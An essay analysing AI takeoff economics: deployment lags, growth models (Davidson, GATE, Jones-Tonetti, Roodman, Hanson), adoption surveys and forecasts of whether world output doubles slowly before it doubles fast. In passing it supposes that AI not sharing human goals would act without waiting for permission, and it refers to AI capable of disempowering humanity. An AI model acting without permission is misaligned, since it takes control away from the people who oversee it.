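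| Change in the lag between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100% | Share that pass, median requirement 10³⁶ | Share that pass, median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by three years | about 35% | about 15% |
| Shrinks by one year | about 55% | about 35% |
| Stays the same | 74% | 49% |
| Grows by one year | about 95% | about 80% |

These estimates treat the length of takeoff as the only factor in the result, and they ignore the effect of lags on AI research. Even so, changing the lag by one year shifts the probability by 15 to 30 percentage points, similar to the 25-point shift from making AI a hundred thousand times easier to train.

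### Why stronger AI might wait less

AI that can do only part of a job is hard to use, because employers have arranged the work for one person who knows the whole context. Businesses can redesign the work around a partial tool, but this typically takes decades, according to Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. If AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in a few years, most businesses won't have finished redesigning by the time AI can do the whole job.

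A company might need to reorganize very little to use AI that can do a whole job. The AI could join much as a remote employee does, by reading the company's documents, using its existing software and taking instructions by message. It could also do most of its own installation. A manager who expects such AI within two years has a good reason not to spend those years rebuilding a department around a weaker system.

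AI companies might cause a similar delay. If a company can use its best systems to speed up its own research, it may prefer that to selling them. Once better AI no longer speeds up research much, the company's main incentive is to sell, and customers who have had only much weaker systems for years could then get superhuman AI. Davidson also suggests that superhuman AI could remove some barriers to its own use, for example by honestly persuading regulators that it can cure diseases. In the worst case, AI that does not share human goals would act without waiting for permission.

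Davidson puts a 15% probability on AI adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it is capable of disempowering humanity. That is about 3% of world output, so output would be far from doubling in four years. His estimate is not higher because he expects AI to be able to do at least 60% of cognitive tasks before it is capable of disempowering humanity. He also thinks companies will want revenue in the meantime, and that if the leading developers won't sell their systems, others will specialise in doing so.

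### Why the last tasks might wait longest

Some barriers to deployment grow as AI improves. Workers and organisations that expect AI to replace them will try to block it, and they have more reason to do so when it threatens whole occupations than when it takes over a few tasks in each. People will also be reluctant to let AI make nearly all important decisions, even with strong evidence that it is safe. Davidson gives the example of resistance to letting AI run the government.

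Physical work adds another delay. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, supposes that AI research and industries that depend heavily on software could change within a few years, but allows roughly another decade for factories, power supplies, transport, regulation and the reorganisation of firms. Enormous profits might speed this up where the obstacle is a lack of incentive, but they would help less where it is a shortage of electricity, skilled people or machines.

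Davidson's guesses imply a growing lag between what AI can do and what businesses use it for. If AI's abilities go from 20% to 100% of tasks in about three years and adoption takes about ten years to cover the same range, the lag is about seven years longer for the last tasks than for the first. If adoption also rises by the same number of percentage points each year, AI only matches what people used to produce, and physical capital keeps pace, the simple formula for the gain from automation implies that output triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. That is well above the doubling required for slow growth to come first.

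However, a longer wait for the last tasks helps a path pass only if it delays the first one-year doubling. In Davidson's production function, cognitive output can rise as much as 64-fold once AI does three-quarters of cognitive tasks, if AI is abundant enough. Output might then double within a year if businesses automated the middle half of tasks quickly, even if people refused to hand over the remaining quarter for decades. Caution about letting AI run governments or judge court cases therefore does little to help a path pass, while slow adoption in ordinary office work would do much more.

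Experience with automation could also shorten deployment lags. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that automating one task often standardises the work around it, which makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate. Davidson thinks that including this effect in the model would make very fast takeoffs somewhat less likely, because in a very fast takeoff AI would have to automate many tasks before anyone had automated neighbouring ones. Very slow takeoffs would also become less likely, because each round of automation would make the next easier.

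Technical barriers seem likely to shrink as AI improves, while political and physical ones may grow. The most important period for the test is when AI goes from doing perhaps a tenth of cognitive work to doing half or more. Most of that work happens on computers and needs no new factories, and few laws require a person to do it. This makes it more likely that the lag shrinks during that period, although Davidson leaned weakly towards a slower economic transition overall.

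### Lags between countries

World output also depends on when AI reaches different countries. Latham-Proença, who works at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, derives a formula for this delay. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. If the quality-adjusted cost of machines halves every h years everywhere, a poorer country follows the leading economies with a lag of

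D = h × log₂(R)

where R is the number of times less favourable the poorer country's ratio of machine costs to labour costs is. Expensive loans, tariffs, unreliable electricity and a shortage of engineers all raise the cost of using machines. Low wages raise R too, because they make workers cheaper to keep.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) considers a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle the worker costs $65,000, so the robot already pays for itself. In Lilongwe, Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the robot would have to become 25 times cheaper, which takes about 14 years if its cost halves every three years. Comparing wages alone exaggerates the difference, because a worker in a poorer country often produces less in a year. Latham-Proença instead compares the cost of labour per unit of work. In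 his central case, the ratio between the richer and poorer country, R, is about 10, which gives a lag of ten years.

He checks this against earlier technologies. The internet and personal computers reached the slowest countries about six years after the fastest, and mobile phones reached them about eight years after. He adds a few more years because poorer countries also tend to use a new technology less intensively once it arrives.

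Under the formula, a lag can also shrink during a takeoff. If machine costs begin to halve every year instead of every three years, the same tenfold disadvantage causes a lag of only 3.3 years. Poorer countries would then accelerate more abruptly than the leading ones did. In the model, faster cost declines shorten the takeoff in the leading economies by the same proportion, so Latham-Proença thinks it is hard to sustain a very fast takeoff with a very long lag between countries.

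His central scenario is much gentler than most of Davidson's simulations. Growth in the leading economies rises to 18% a year over 15 years and then stays there. At that rate, output doubles in slightly less than four years, because he compounds growth continuously. It never doubles in a single year.

The lagging countries are too small a part of the world economy to change the sequence much. Low- and middle-income countries other than China have 5.4 billion people with an average income of $4,200 a year. Their combined income is about $23 trillion, a fifth of world output of roughly $110 trillion.

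In a simple calculation, uneven adoption makes it slightly harder for world output to double slowly before it doubles fast. Suppose growth climbs in a straight line in the leading economies, while the lagging fifth of the world economy keeps growing at 3% until after the year of fast doubling. The climb must then last about 2.3 years for the slow doubling to come first, compared with 2.1 if every country climbs together. If the leading economies produced only a quarter of world output, the climb would have to last about 3.3 years.

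Slow-growing countries hold back the world total most while they are still a large part of it, during the years of moderate growth when a four-year doubling has to happen. By the time output doubles in a year, the leading economies have grown so much that the others hardly affect the total. A lag between countries matters far more to people in the lagging countries. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, their average income after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

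### How fast businesses are adopting AI

The evidence so far covers only the early stages of AI adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three US surveys from late 2025.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers who use it at work every day | 12% |
| Workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% |

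The figures for firms and workers differ mostly because large employers adopt AI more often. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the Census Bureau's survey, weighting firms by employment raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%.

All of these numbers are upper limits on how much work AI does. A firm in which everyone uses AI for an hour a week counts as an adopter, although AI is involved in perhaps a fortieth of its working time. In one of the surveys, about 35% of senior executives said they personally used AI for up to an hour a week, and another 29% for one to five hours.

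Adoption is growing quickly but not explosively. The share of workers who use generative AI at work rose by 9.7 percentage points in the year to November 2025. The share of firms using AI rose by 3.9 points in the year to September. The reported share of firms then jumped, mainly because the Census Bureau broadened its question from using AI "in producing goods or services" to using it in any business function.

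The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms said they used AI in response to the new question, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. Allen found that firms' expectations at the start of 2025 matched their AI use by June. If their more recent expectations were as accurate, adoption continued to rise by only a few percentage points every six months.

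The effect on productivity is still hard to see. Output per hour in American businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives the long-run average as about 2%. By Davidson's arithmetic, AI that did 6% of cognitive tasks would add about 3% to output. If businesses had reached that level over the past three years, AI would have added about one percentage point to annual growth. An effect that large could be present only if something else had slowed productivity growth by nearly as much.

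Economists disagree about whether AI explains any of the recent growth. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks AI is making a large contribution, because output in information and communication technology has risen while employment there has fallen. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour also rises without new technology when firms shed staff they no longer need after a downturn. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cited in The Nightly, found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after excluding the effect of investment, much of it in data centres.

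ENS (2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said that sales per employee had not changed over the previous three years, although the share of firms using AI had risen from 61% to 71% in about a year.

These figures may mean that AI still can't do many tasks without a great deal of supervision, which would leave businesses little unused ability to catch up on. They may also mean that AI can already do much more than businesses use it for, so that a backlog is building up. In the second case, AI that is easier to install could release several years of delayed gains at once, making the path more likely to fail the test. The surveys can't distinguish between the two cases because they record whether firms use AI, not how long firms took to adopt each use after AI became capable of it.

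## Capital and hard-to-automate tasks: what other growth models imply

Doubling world output in a year would mean raising annual production of goods and services from about $110 trillion to about $220 trillion. Software could supply part of the increase. The rest would require buildings, vehicles, power stations and machines, and people would still have to do any work that AI couldn't. Growth models differ on how much shortages of capital and labor would slow the economy, and so on whether output would ever double in a year.

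### The ceiling in Davidson's model

In the Full Takeoff Model, the main shortage is physical capital. If capital and technology stay fixed while cognitive work becomes unlimited, output rises to a ceiling of

α^(1/σ)

times its starting level. Capital's share of output, α, is one half, and σ, the ease of substituting cognitive work for capital, is −0.5, so the ceiling is 4. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* notes that going from 100 billion AI workers to a trillion might therefore raise output by much less than a factor of two. If they join about three billion people, the equation gives an increase of roughly 25%. Davidson chose this σ because he thought billions of very fast minds could speed up research far more than they could increase the supply of goods and services.

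A fourfold rise in output takes two doublings. The first occurs when cognitive work reaches 5.8 times its starting level, but the second would require infinite cognitive work.

This makes it hard for AI's cognitive work alone to produce a slow doubling and then a fast one, because cognitive work would have to grow much faster in the final year than in the years before it. Suppose other growth continues at 3% a year. For output to double over four years, cognitive work must first reach four times its original level. For output to double again within the next year, cognitive work must reach about 170 times its original level, a 42-fold increase in twelve months. New capital built during the transition lowers the required increase to perhaps tenfold. Such increases do occur in the simulations. A year before full automation, the median doubling time for the efficiency of algorithms is 0.2 years,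 which would make them 32 times as efficient if sustained for a year.

After the fourfold rise in output, growth depends on how fast people can build capital. Suppose the world today invests a quarter of its output, its capital is worth three years of output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. Capital then grows at about 3% a year. With four times the output, it would grow at about 28% a year, and output would double every two and a half years. For output to double every year, each unit of capital would have to produce about nine times as much as today. Unlimited cognitive work supplies a factor of four, so general productivity must supply the remaining factor of 2.2, which takes about 80 years at 1% growth a year.

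Davidson calls such a delay unrealistically long, but AI doesn't speed up general productivity in his model, so the model can't shorten it. In the model, a one-year doubling comes either during the jump in cognitive work or several decades later. Some of the 74% of paths that pass may have no one-year doubling for a very long time.

Davidson gives two conditions for a sudden jump in output. The economy must move quickly from needing people to not needing them, and soon afterwards it must have enough capital to replace people many times over. Computers can meet the second condition, because the chips that trained an AI system can immediately run copies of it. But there is no stockpile of hundreds of millions of robots, so automating physical work can transform the economy only as fast as factories can make the machines.

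### GATE and investors who plan ahead

Davidson also preset how fast spending on AI grows after the "wake-up". Epoch AI's *GATE* instead derives investment from what would be worthwhile. An imaginary planner who knows the future divides each year's output, Y, according to

consumption = Y − investment in chips − AI research − investment in other capital

and chooses the path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, counting later consumption for less. Output comes from labour tasks, which AI gradually takes over, and from capital. Users can add an input such as land, which no amount of investment can increase.

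In GATE, expanding the capital stock quickly costs extra. Suppose, for illustration, that expanding it by a fraction i in one year costs i + 2i² times the value of the stock at the start of that year. Doubling the stock in one year then costs three times its initial value, while adding a quarter of the initial stock in each of four years costs about 1.4 times that value. A planner who expects automation will therefore start building early, which raises output before AI can do most tasks and makes a four-year doubling more likely to come first. However, people who know they will soon be rich have less reason to save, which has the opposite effect.

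GATE's users can change how well AI and people substitute for each other, the returns to research, the cost of rapid building, the limits on chip efficiency and the computing power that full automation requires. They can also choose whether workers whose tasks AI takes over all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force.

In Davidson's equations, when unlimited AI does half of all cognitive tasks, cognitive output is eight times its original level if the displaced workers move to other tasks and four times if they stop working. With capital fixed, world output is 2.2 times its original level in the first case and 1.8 times in the second. Full automation gives the same output either way, so if displaced workers stay idle, more of the growth comes at the end and a path is more likely to fail the test.

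An optional setting removes the planner's perfect knowledge, so investors begin unsure how much computing power automation requires and revise their beliefs as they see results. Epoch AI expects this to make investment more moderate, but it could make it more abrupt if a striking result convinces everyone at once.

GATE leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, but this hardly affects the test. If growth before the acceleration is 2% instead of 3%, a straight-line climb has to last only about a month longer to pass. *On Not Feeling the AGI* raises a more serious objection, which Epoch AI acknowledges. GATE also leaves out the regulatory, legal and social obstacles that could make deployment lags grow or shrink.

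Epoch AI built GATE to compare scenarios. To get a probability for the four-before-one test, a user would have to decide how likely each combination of settings is, run the model many times and count the paths that pass.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Many economists expect AI to have a far smaller effect on growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford have worked out one reason in detail. In their model, described by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, output depends on many tasks, all of them essential:

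Y = Z · [ Σ aᵢ · Yᵢ^ρ ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

Yᵢ = (machine productivity × machines) + (worker productivity × workers)

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that the economy performs, aᵢ is the task's importance, and Z covers everything else that affects productivity. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task. The parameter ρ works between tasks as it does in Davidson's model, so the slowest tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit output.

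Growth can be fast despite weak links if machines improve quickly enough. Suppose machines do half of all tasks, ρ is −1, and workers do not switch tasks. If machines improve 3% a year faster than people, this adds about 15% to output over a decade. If machines become two and a half times as productive every year, roughly the growth of effective compute in Davidson's original model, output rises by 43% in the first year. In both cases output can at most double, because people still do the other half of the tasks, but in the second case it gets most of the way there within a few years.

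The models also differ on what happens when a machine takes over a task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches when machines become as cheap as workers, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain builds up afterwards as the machines improve. Davidson expects AI to be much cheaper than people as soon as it can do a task, because automation is held back by AI's ability rather than its cost. When he wrote, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost perhaps $10 an hour. If he is right, each newly automated task can raise output immediately, and a burst of automation can cause a burst of growth.

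Jones and Tonetti base their projections on American economic history. Since 1950, machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Workers' improvement and all other sources of productivity growth together came to about −0.1% a year. If firms had automated no tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. These results depend on estimates of which tasks firms automated and when, which Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT, in what they call a "heroic measurement".

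If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. At that rate, output takes 28 years to double, so it doesn't double within four years, let alone one, by that date. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite in about 2060. Income can't actually become infinite, but output on such a path must at some point double within a year.

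Whether output doubles slowly before it doubles fast depends on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose output is proportional to d^(−m), where d is the number of years left before income becomes infinite. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/m) times as long as the next one. The path passes the four-before-one test if this ratio is at most 4, which means m is at least one half.

On this curve the growth rate is m/d. If growth were 2% in 2026, with 34 years to go, m would be 0.68, and output would grow 2.4-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling. If growth were 1.5%, output would only about double in those four years, which would barely meet the test. Jones and Tonetti's actual path probably bends more sharply, because the explosion starts only once machines have taken over the last weak links. That path could therefore fail the test, even though the acceleration takes decades to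 arrive. Jones and Tonetti assign no probabilities to their two scenarios, so a reader has to estimate how likely each one is and whether it passes.

The numbers are also unsettled. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft puts the gap between machines and workers at five percentage points or more. Growth eventually reached at least 5% in every scenario, but output was only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. A scenario in which people always kept a small set of tasks looked almost the same for 75 years as one in which machines eventually did everything.

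In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey doubts that this model will change the minds of people who expect fast growth. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, but real companies would have enormous incentives to work on the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out AI that directly improves its own successors. Instead, ideas lead to more ideas slowly, by raising output and then research spending. Adding targeted work on bottlenecks and direct AI self-improvement would bring the acceleration forward, but would not necessarily make it more gradual.

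### Machines that build machines

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, focuses on the weakest part of Davidson's model. It assumes that AI and robots can already do all work, and calculates how fast they could build more factories with existing technology.

In the simplest version, investors divert a share s of the existing economy's output, Y, into a fully automated sector. That sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital, K, grows each year by

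g·K + s·Y

where g is the rate at which the sector can reproduce itself. Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy, which requires capital worth v years of output. The time this takes is

T = ln(1 + g·v / s) / g

If v is 3, the formula gives these times in years:

| Share of output invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
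| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 8.8 |

The post's sample times are about five years when investors divert 13% of output and about twelve years when they divert 0.1%, close to those in the middle column. The amount invested matters surprisingly little because a small sector that keeps doubling soon catches up.

A more detailed version divides the American economy into 71 industries, each using the others' products. At first the economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to grow at full speed. An imaginary planner keeps consumption at its present level and puts everything else into growth. Output of machinery and metals then doubles within months. Power and other utilities grow most slowly of the four key industries, so the post treats their output as the best single guide to the size of the economy.

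| | Robots and AI cost nothing | Robots and AI at estimated cost | Estimated cost, all machines running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until utilities double | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Years until they reach four times their original output | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Years until they reach eight times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| Eventual doubling time, in years | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.98 |

If world output followed these paths, all three would contain a four-year doubling before any one-year doubling. A one-year doubling never happens with normal working hours, and when machines run day and night it happens only after output has grown at least fourfold. On the stricter test, which requires an eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling, the second path barely passes and the other two fail, if we interpolate between the figures and assume 3% growth beforehand.

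The post gives no probability for either test, and its paths describe only the United States. Construction delays would also make a one-year doubling less likely. If people save half of output and new factories take half a year to build, utilities double in 4.3 years and then again in another 2.3. Delays also lower the eventual growth rate. The day-and-night economy doubles in just under a year, so even a short delay would probably push its doubling time above one year.

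The economy would need tens of millions of robots within a few years, but robot production is less of a limit than energy and raw materials, which are harder to expand. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, because most of them are in use and parts from a house are little use in building a factory.

With better technology, the automated sector could grow faster. Because it grows alongside the old economy, Christiano's additive model applies, and world output doubles slowly first as long as the sector grows less than about 3.2-fold a year. A sector with a g of 0.9 grows about 2.5-fold a year, well below that limit. The slow doubling would fail to come first only if AI invented much faster ways of making things before anyone had built many ordinary robot factories.

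### How strongly shortages bind, and for how long

The size of the jump in Davidson's model is very sensitive to σ. Economists more often use the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − σ). The table shows the largest effect that unlimited cognitive work can have while capital and technology stay fixed.

| σ | Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output, as a multiple of today's |
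|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −1.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

At an elasticity of 1 there is no ceiling. Davidson's simpler equations use that value, and in them output doubles about every 13 months with full automation and effective compute growing at 100% a year. But Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Young of only 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, which would put the economy in the last two rows. In that case, even unlimited thinking could not double output in a year without a large increase in capital. Young's estimate describes past machines and workers, so it may be too low for an economy in which AI can redesign production, but it is enough to make the jump doubtful.

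Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, also argue that AI can expand at the speed of computing while physical capital and labour cannot. They therefore criticise macroeconomists for treating AI as ordinary capital, and computer scientists for applying AI's growth rates to the whole economy.

How long capital stays scarce depends mainly on whether machines can build more machines without people. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, such results rest on a "knife edge", because growth eventually slows if returns to capital diminish even slightly.

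That criticism is correct for the long run, but the four-before-one test concerns only the first few doublings. Suppose output is proportional to capital raised to the power 0.9. After capital has doubled three times, each unit still produces 81% as much as before. Growth would be somewhat slower, but output would be more than six times its original level. An exponent much lower than 0.9 could stop the acceleration before output doubled in a year.

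Scarce materials might have that effect. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* says there is not enough oil for an economy ten times as large. The reply is that factories can turn gas and coal into oil, and that building capital takes less oil than other fossil fuels. A commenter on an earlier copy, *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, estimates that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces. But a slow doubling followed by a fast one requires only about a fourfold increase in output, so a limit at ten times today's economy would come too late to affect the result. Automated production would also need less of some inputs. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* notes that a mine without people needs no offices, driver's cabs, lunches or payroll department.

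Scarce capital and scarce human labour have opposite effects on the test. If capital is scarce, plentiful AI can't raise output much until machines have built more machines. With anything like today's technology, that process either passes the test or never produces a one-year doubling. If a few essential tasks still need scarce human labour, growth shifts towards the end of automation, as it does with a low ρ in Davidson's model.

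Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect rapid growth in physical production to start after AI has rapidly improved itself, and to be slower than that improvement. They describe three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories without them, and finally uses nanotechnology. If the first stage doubled world output within a year, before any four-year doubling, output would not have doubled slowly first, however gradually the robot factories grew afterwards. If better-directed workers with existing machines could raise output by only half, the first one-year doubling could not happen until the robot factories were running, and a four-year doubling would probably come before it.

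## What history and forecasters suggest

Growth models project future output from assumptions about AI and machinery. Two other sources of evidence are how quickly world output has accelerated in the past and what people who have thought about the question expect.

### Past doublings

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* lists how long each doubling of world output took and divides each doubling time by the next. A ratio of 2 means a doubling took twice as long as the one after it.

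| Doubling that ended around | Years it took | Average growth per year | Previous doubling time divided by this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1,055 | 0.07% | 0.5 |
| 1500 | 539 | 0.13% | 2.0 |
| 1820 | 223 | 0.31% | 2.4 |
| 1870 | 83 | 0.84% | 2.7 |
| 1913 | 33 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 1940 | 31 | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 1962 | 26 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 23 | 3.1% | 0.7 |
| 2019 | 19 | 3.7% | 1.2 |

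A path fails the four-before-one test only if its ratio is roughly 4 or more just before output doubles in a year. No ratio since 1100 has been higher than 2.7.

If growth accelerated as much as it did through the industrial revolution, world output would reach a one-year doubling and pass the test. Between 1100 and 1913, the doubling time fell from 1,055 years to 33, a factor of 32. If today's doubling time of 23 years fell by the same four ratios, the next doublings would take about 12, 5, 1.8 and 0.7 years. Output would more than double in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the path would also pass the eight-before-two test.

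AI Impacts searched a longer record for exceptions and found two cases in which output doubled in n years without having already doubled in 4n years or less. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without having doubled before in 24,000 years or less. Farming began around 9000 BC, so both cases are probably part of the same transition.

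There is little evidence for the older case. Output seems to have grown by $0.6 billion in the 15,000 years just before 10,000 BC, but it needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double. AI Impacts extrapolated that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years at that pace.

Nobody recorded output in those times, so scholars infer it mostly from population. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) starts with output in 10,000 BC, which he calculates by multiplying 4 million people by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. He quotes the compilers of a widely used set of ancient population figures, who half-jokingly admitted that they occasionally made numbers up.

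Sparse data may also make early accelerations look gentler than they were. Roodman's first two data points are 5,000 years apart, so a burst of growth between them followed by a long pause would look like slow, steady growth.

Farming and industry are the only two large accelerations in the historical record, and only farming fails the equivalent of the four-before-one test. Two cases are too few to give a useful probability for a third, but farming is a precedent for an acceleration abrupt enough to fail the test.

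### Roodman's model of accelerating growth

Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a statistical model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, a larger economy tends to grow faster because it can invest more in new technology.

He illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, so it rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which triples all four. Output then rises ninefold, to 36.

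Without random shocks, the growth rate in such a model is proportional to

Y^B

where Y is world output. In a comment on the forum essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman estimated B at about 0.55. Each doubling of output then makes growth 1.46 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Doubling times that shrink like this add up to a finite total, which means that output becomes infinite on a definite date.

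Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death and the world wars, then simulated 10,000 paths starting from 2019. The median date of infinite output was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026) again gives a median of 2047 and finds an explosion all but inevitable if the model is right. He contrasts this with a conventional forecast in which growth slows to 2.5% a year or less, as population stops growing and poorer countries catch up with richer ones.

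Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, although his model projects it. Innovations take time to spread, and shortages that the model leaves out would eventually matter. In a version with natural resources, rapid growth exhausts them and output collapses. He takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

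On the smooth version of Roodman's curve, the first one-year doubling begins about three years before output becomes infinite. Output grows about 4.4-fold in the four years before that, so the path easily passes four-before-one. It passes eight-before-two by the same margin, because the curve has the same shape at every scale. The path would fail either test only if B were above 2, nearly four times Roodman's estimate.

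Researchers could also test Roodman's simulated paths. Each path gives output over time, and almost all of them explode, so almost all contain a one-year doubling. A program would only need to use short time steps near the end and check for a slower doubling in the four years before the one-year doubling. Roodman published the code for the 2020 version, but nobody seems to have published a count of the paths that pass. The smooth curve passes by a wide margin, which suggests that most paths would too.

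That share would probably be too high, because the model treats shocks in different periods as unrelated. Roodman fitted the model to the data before 1820, 1870 and 1913 in turn, and each time actual output was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions. If the shocks were unrelated, three such results in a row would happen about once in a thousand times. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than the model can easily explain, and the next acceleration could be too.

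The model has also overpredicted recent growth. All four observations from 1990 on are unusually low. The model's smooth curve implies growth of about 9% in 2026, roughly three times the actual rate. If the same curve started from actual growth, it would reach infinite output in about 60 years instead of 21.

*How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* points out that the model's predicted date for a growth explosion has kept moving later in recent decades, and suggests that a sudden period of faster growth could still follow. If world output stayed below the model's curve for years and then caught up quickly, it would accelerate more sharply than the curve does. Output might then double fast without first doubling slowly, even if Roodman is right about the long-run trend.

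Earlier predictions of this kind have failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected that world population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke. By 2020, when Roodman wrote, population growth had fallen to half its 1968 peak.

### Hanson's separate eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argues that the growth rate is roughly constant within an era and rises when a new kind of economy takes over. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming. In the industrial era, it would eventually double every 6.3 years.

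Hanson combines an old economy, x, with a new one, y, using

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, Hanson adds the two together, as Christiano does with people and AI. The higher a is, the sharper the change. He estimates a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Farming mostly replaced hunting, since both needed the same land and workers, whereas industry and farming helped each other grow.

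This matches AI Impacts' finding that farming was the only exception. But the agreement is weak confirmation because both analyses rely heavily on economist Brad DeLong's historical estimates.

If growth in the next era speeds up by the same factor as in an earlier jump, output will double every one to two and a half weeks. Even a transition as gradual as the industrial one would then fail the four-before-one test. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and 3% growth beforehand, output would rise by only about 38% in the four years before the first one-year doubling. The transition would pass only if the new economy's doubling time were at least about a month, or about seven months if the old and new economies simply added together, as in Christiano's model.

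Hanson's simpler model, which adds the eras together, gives a much wider range of estimates for the next doubling time, from about two and a half weeks to four years. The fastest would fail the test, and the slowest would never produce a one-year doubling.

Hanson's preferred model has not predicted recent growth well. It implied that by 2020 output would double about every 12 or 13 years, but at its present pace output takes about 23 years to double. One of his methods dated the next era to 1976 or 1996, and another to 2067 or 2075. He found his estimates of timing less reliable than his estimates of speed.

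World output is very likely to double slowly before it doubles fast if growth follows Roodman's smooth curve, but unlikely to if it follows Hanson's preferred model. We can't tell from the historical data which is right. A model of separate eras fits the burst of growth in the nineteenth century and the steadier growth since 1990 better than a smooth curve does, but Hanson has only two transitions from which to estimate the speed and sharpness of a third.

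### Forecasts on Metaculus

In April 2025, 221 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 57% chance, with a range of 40% to 65%, that a four-year doubling of world output would come before a one-year doubling. The forecast was still 57% in October, with 222 forecasters.

The eight-before-two question on Metaculus had only 45 forecasters in 2025, and they gave it a 61% chance. This is surprising because eight-before-two is usually harder to pass than four-before-one when growth accelerates all the way to a one-year doubling. In Davidson's simulations, eight-before-two passed 47% of the time, compared with 74% for four-before-one.

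The two groups may have held different views, and four percentage points is a small difference with so few forecasters. The eight-before-two question is also easier to satisfy as worded, since its title only concerns which doubling finishes first.

These answers would also be consistent if the forecaster expected growth to rise only moderately. If growth reached 12% a year and stayed there, output would double in about six years. An eight-year doubling would happen before any two-year doubling, but neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling would ever happen. A forecaster who finds this future likely could reasonably think eight-before-two has the better chance, but one who is confident that output will eventually double in a year has much less reason to.

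In October 2025, 163 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of May 2042 for transformative AI in a related forecast on Kiely's question page. Davidson's slower run reached full automation at about the same time, in a median year of 2043. Timelines alone therefore don't explain why the Metaculus figure is 17 points below Davidson's 74%.

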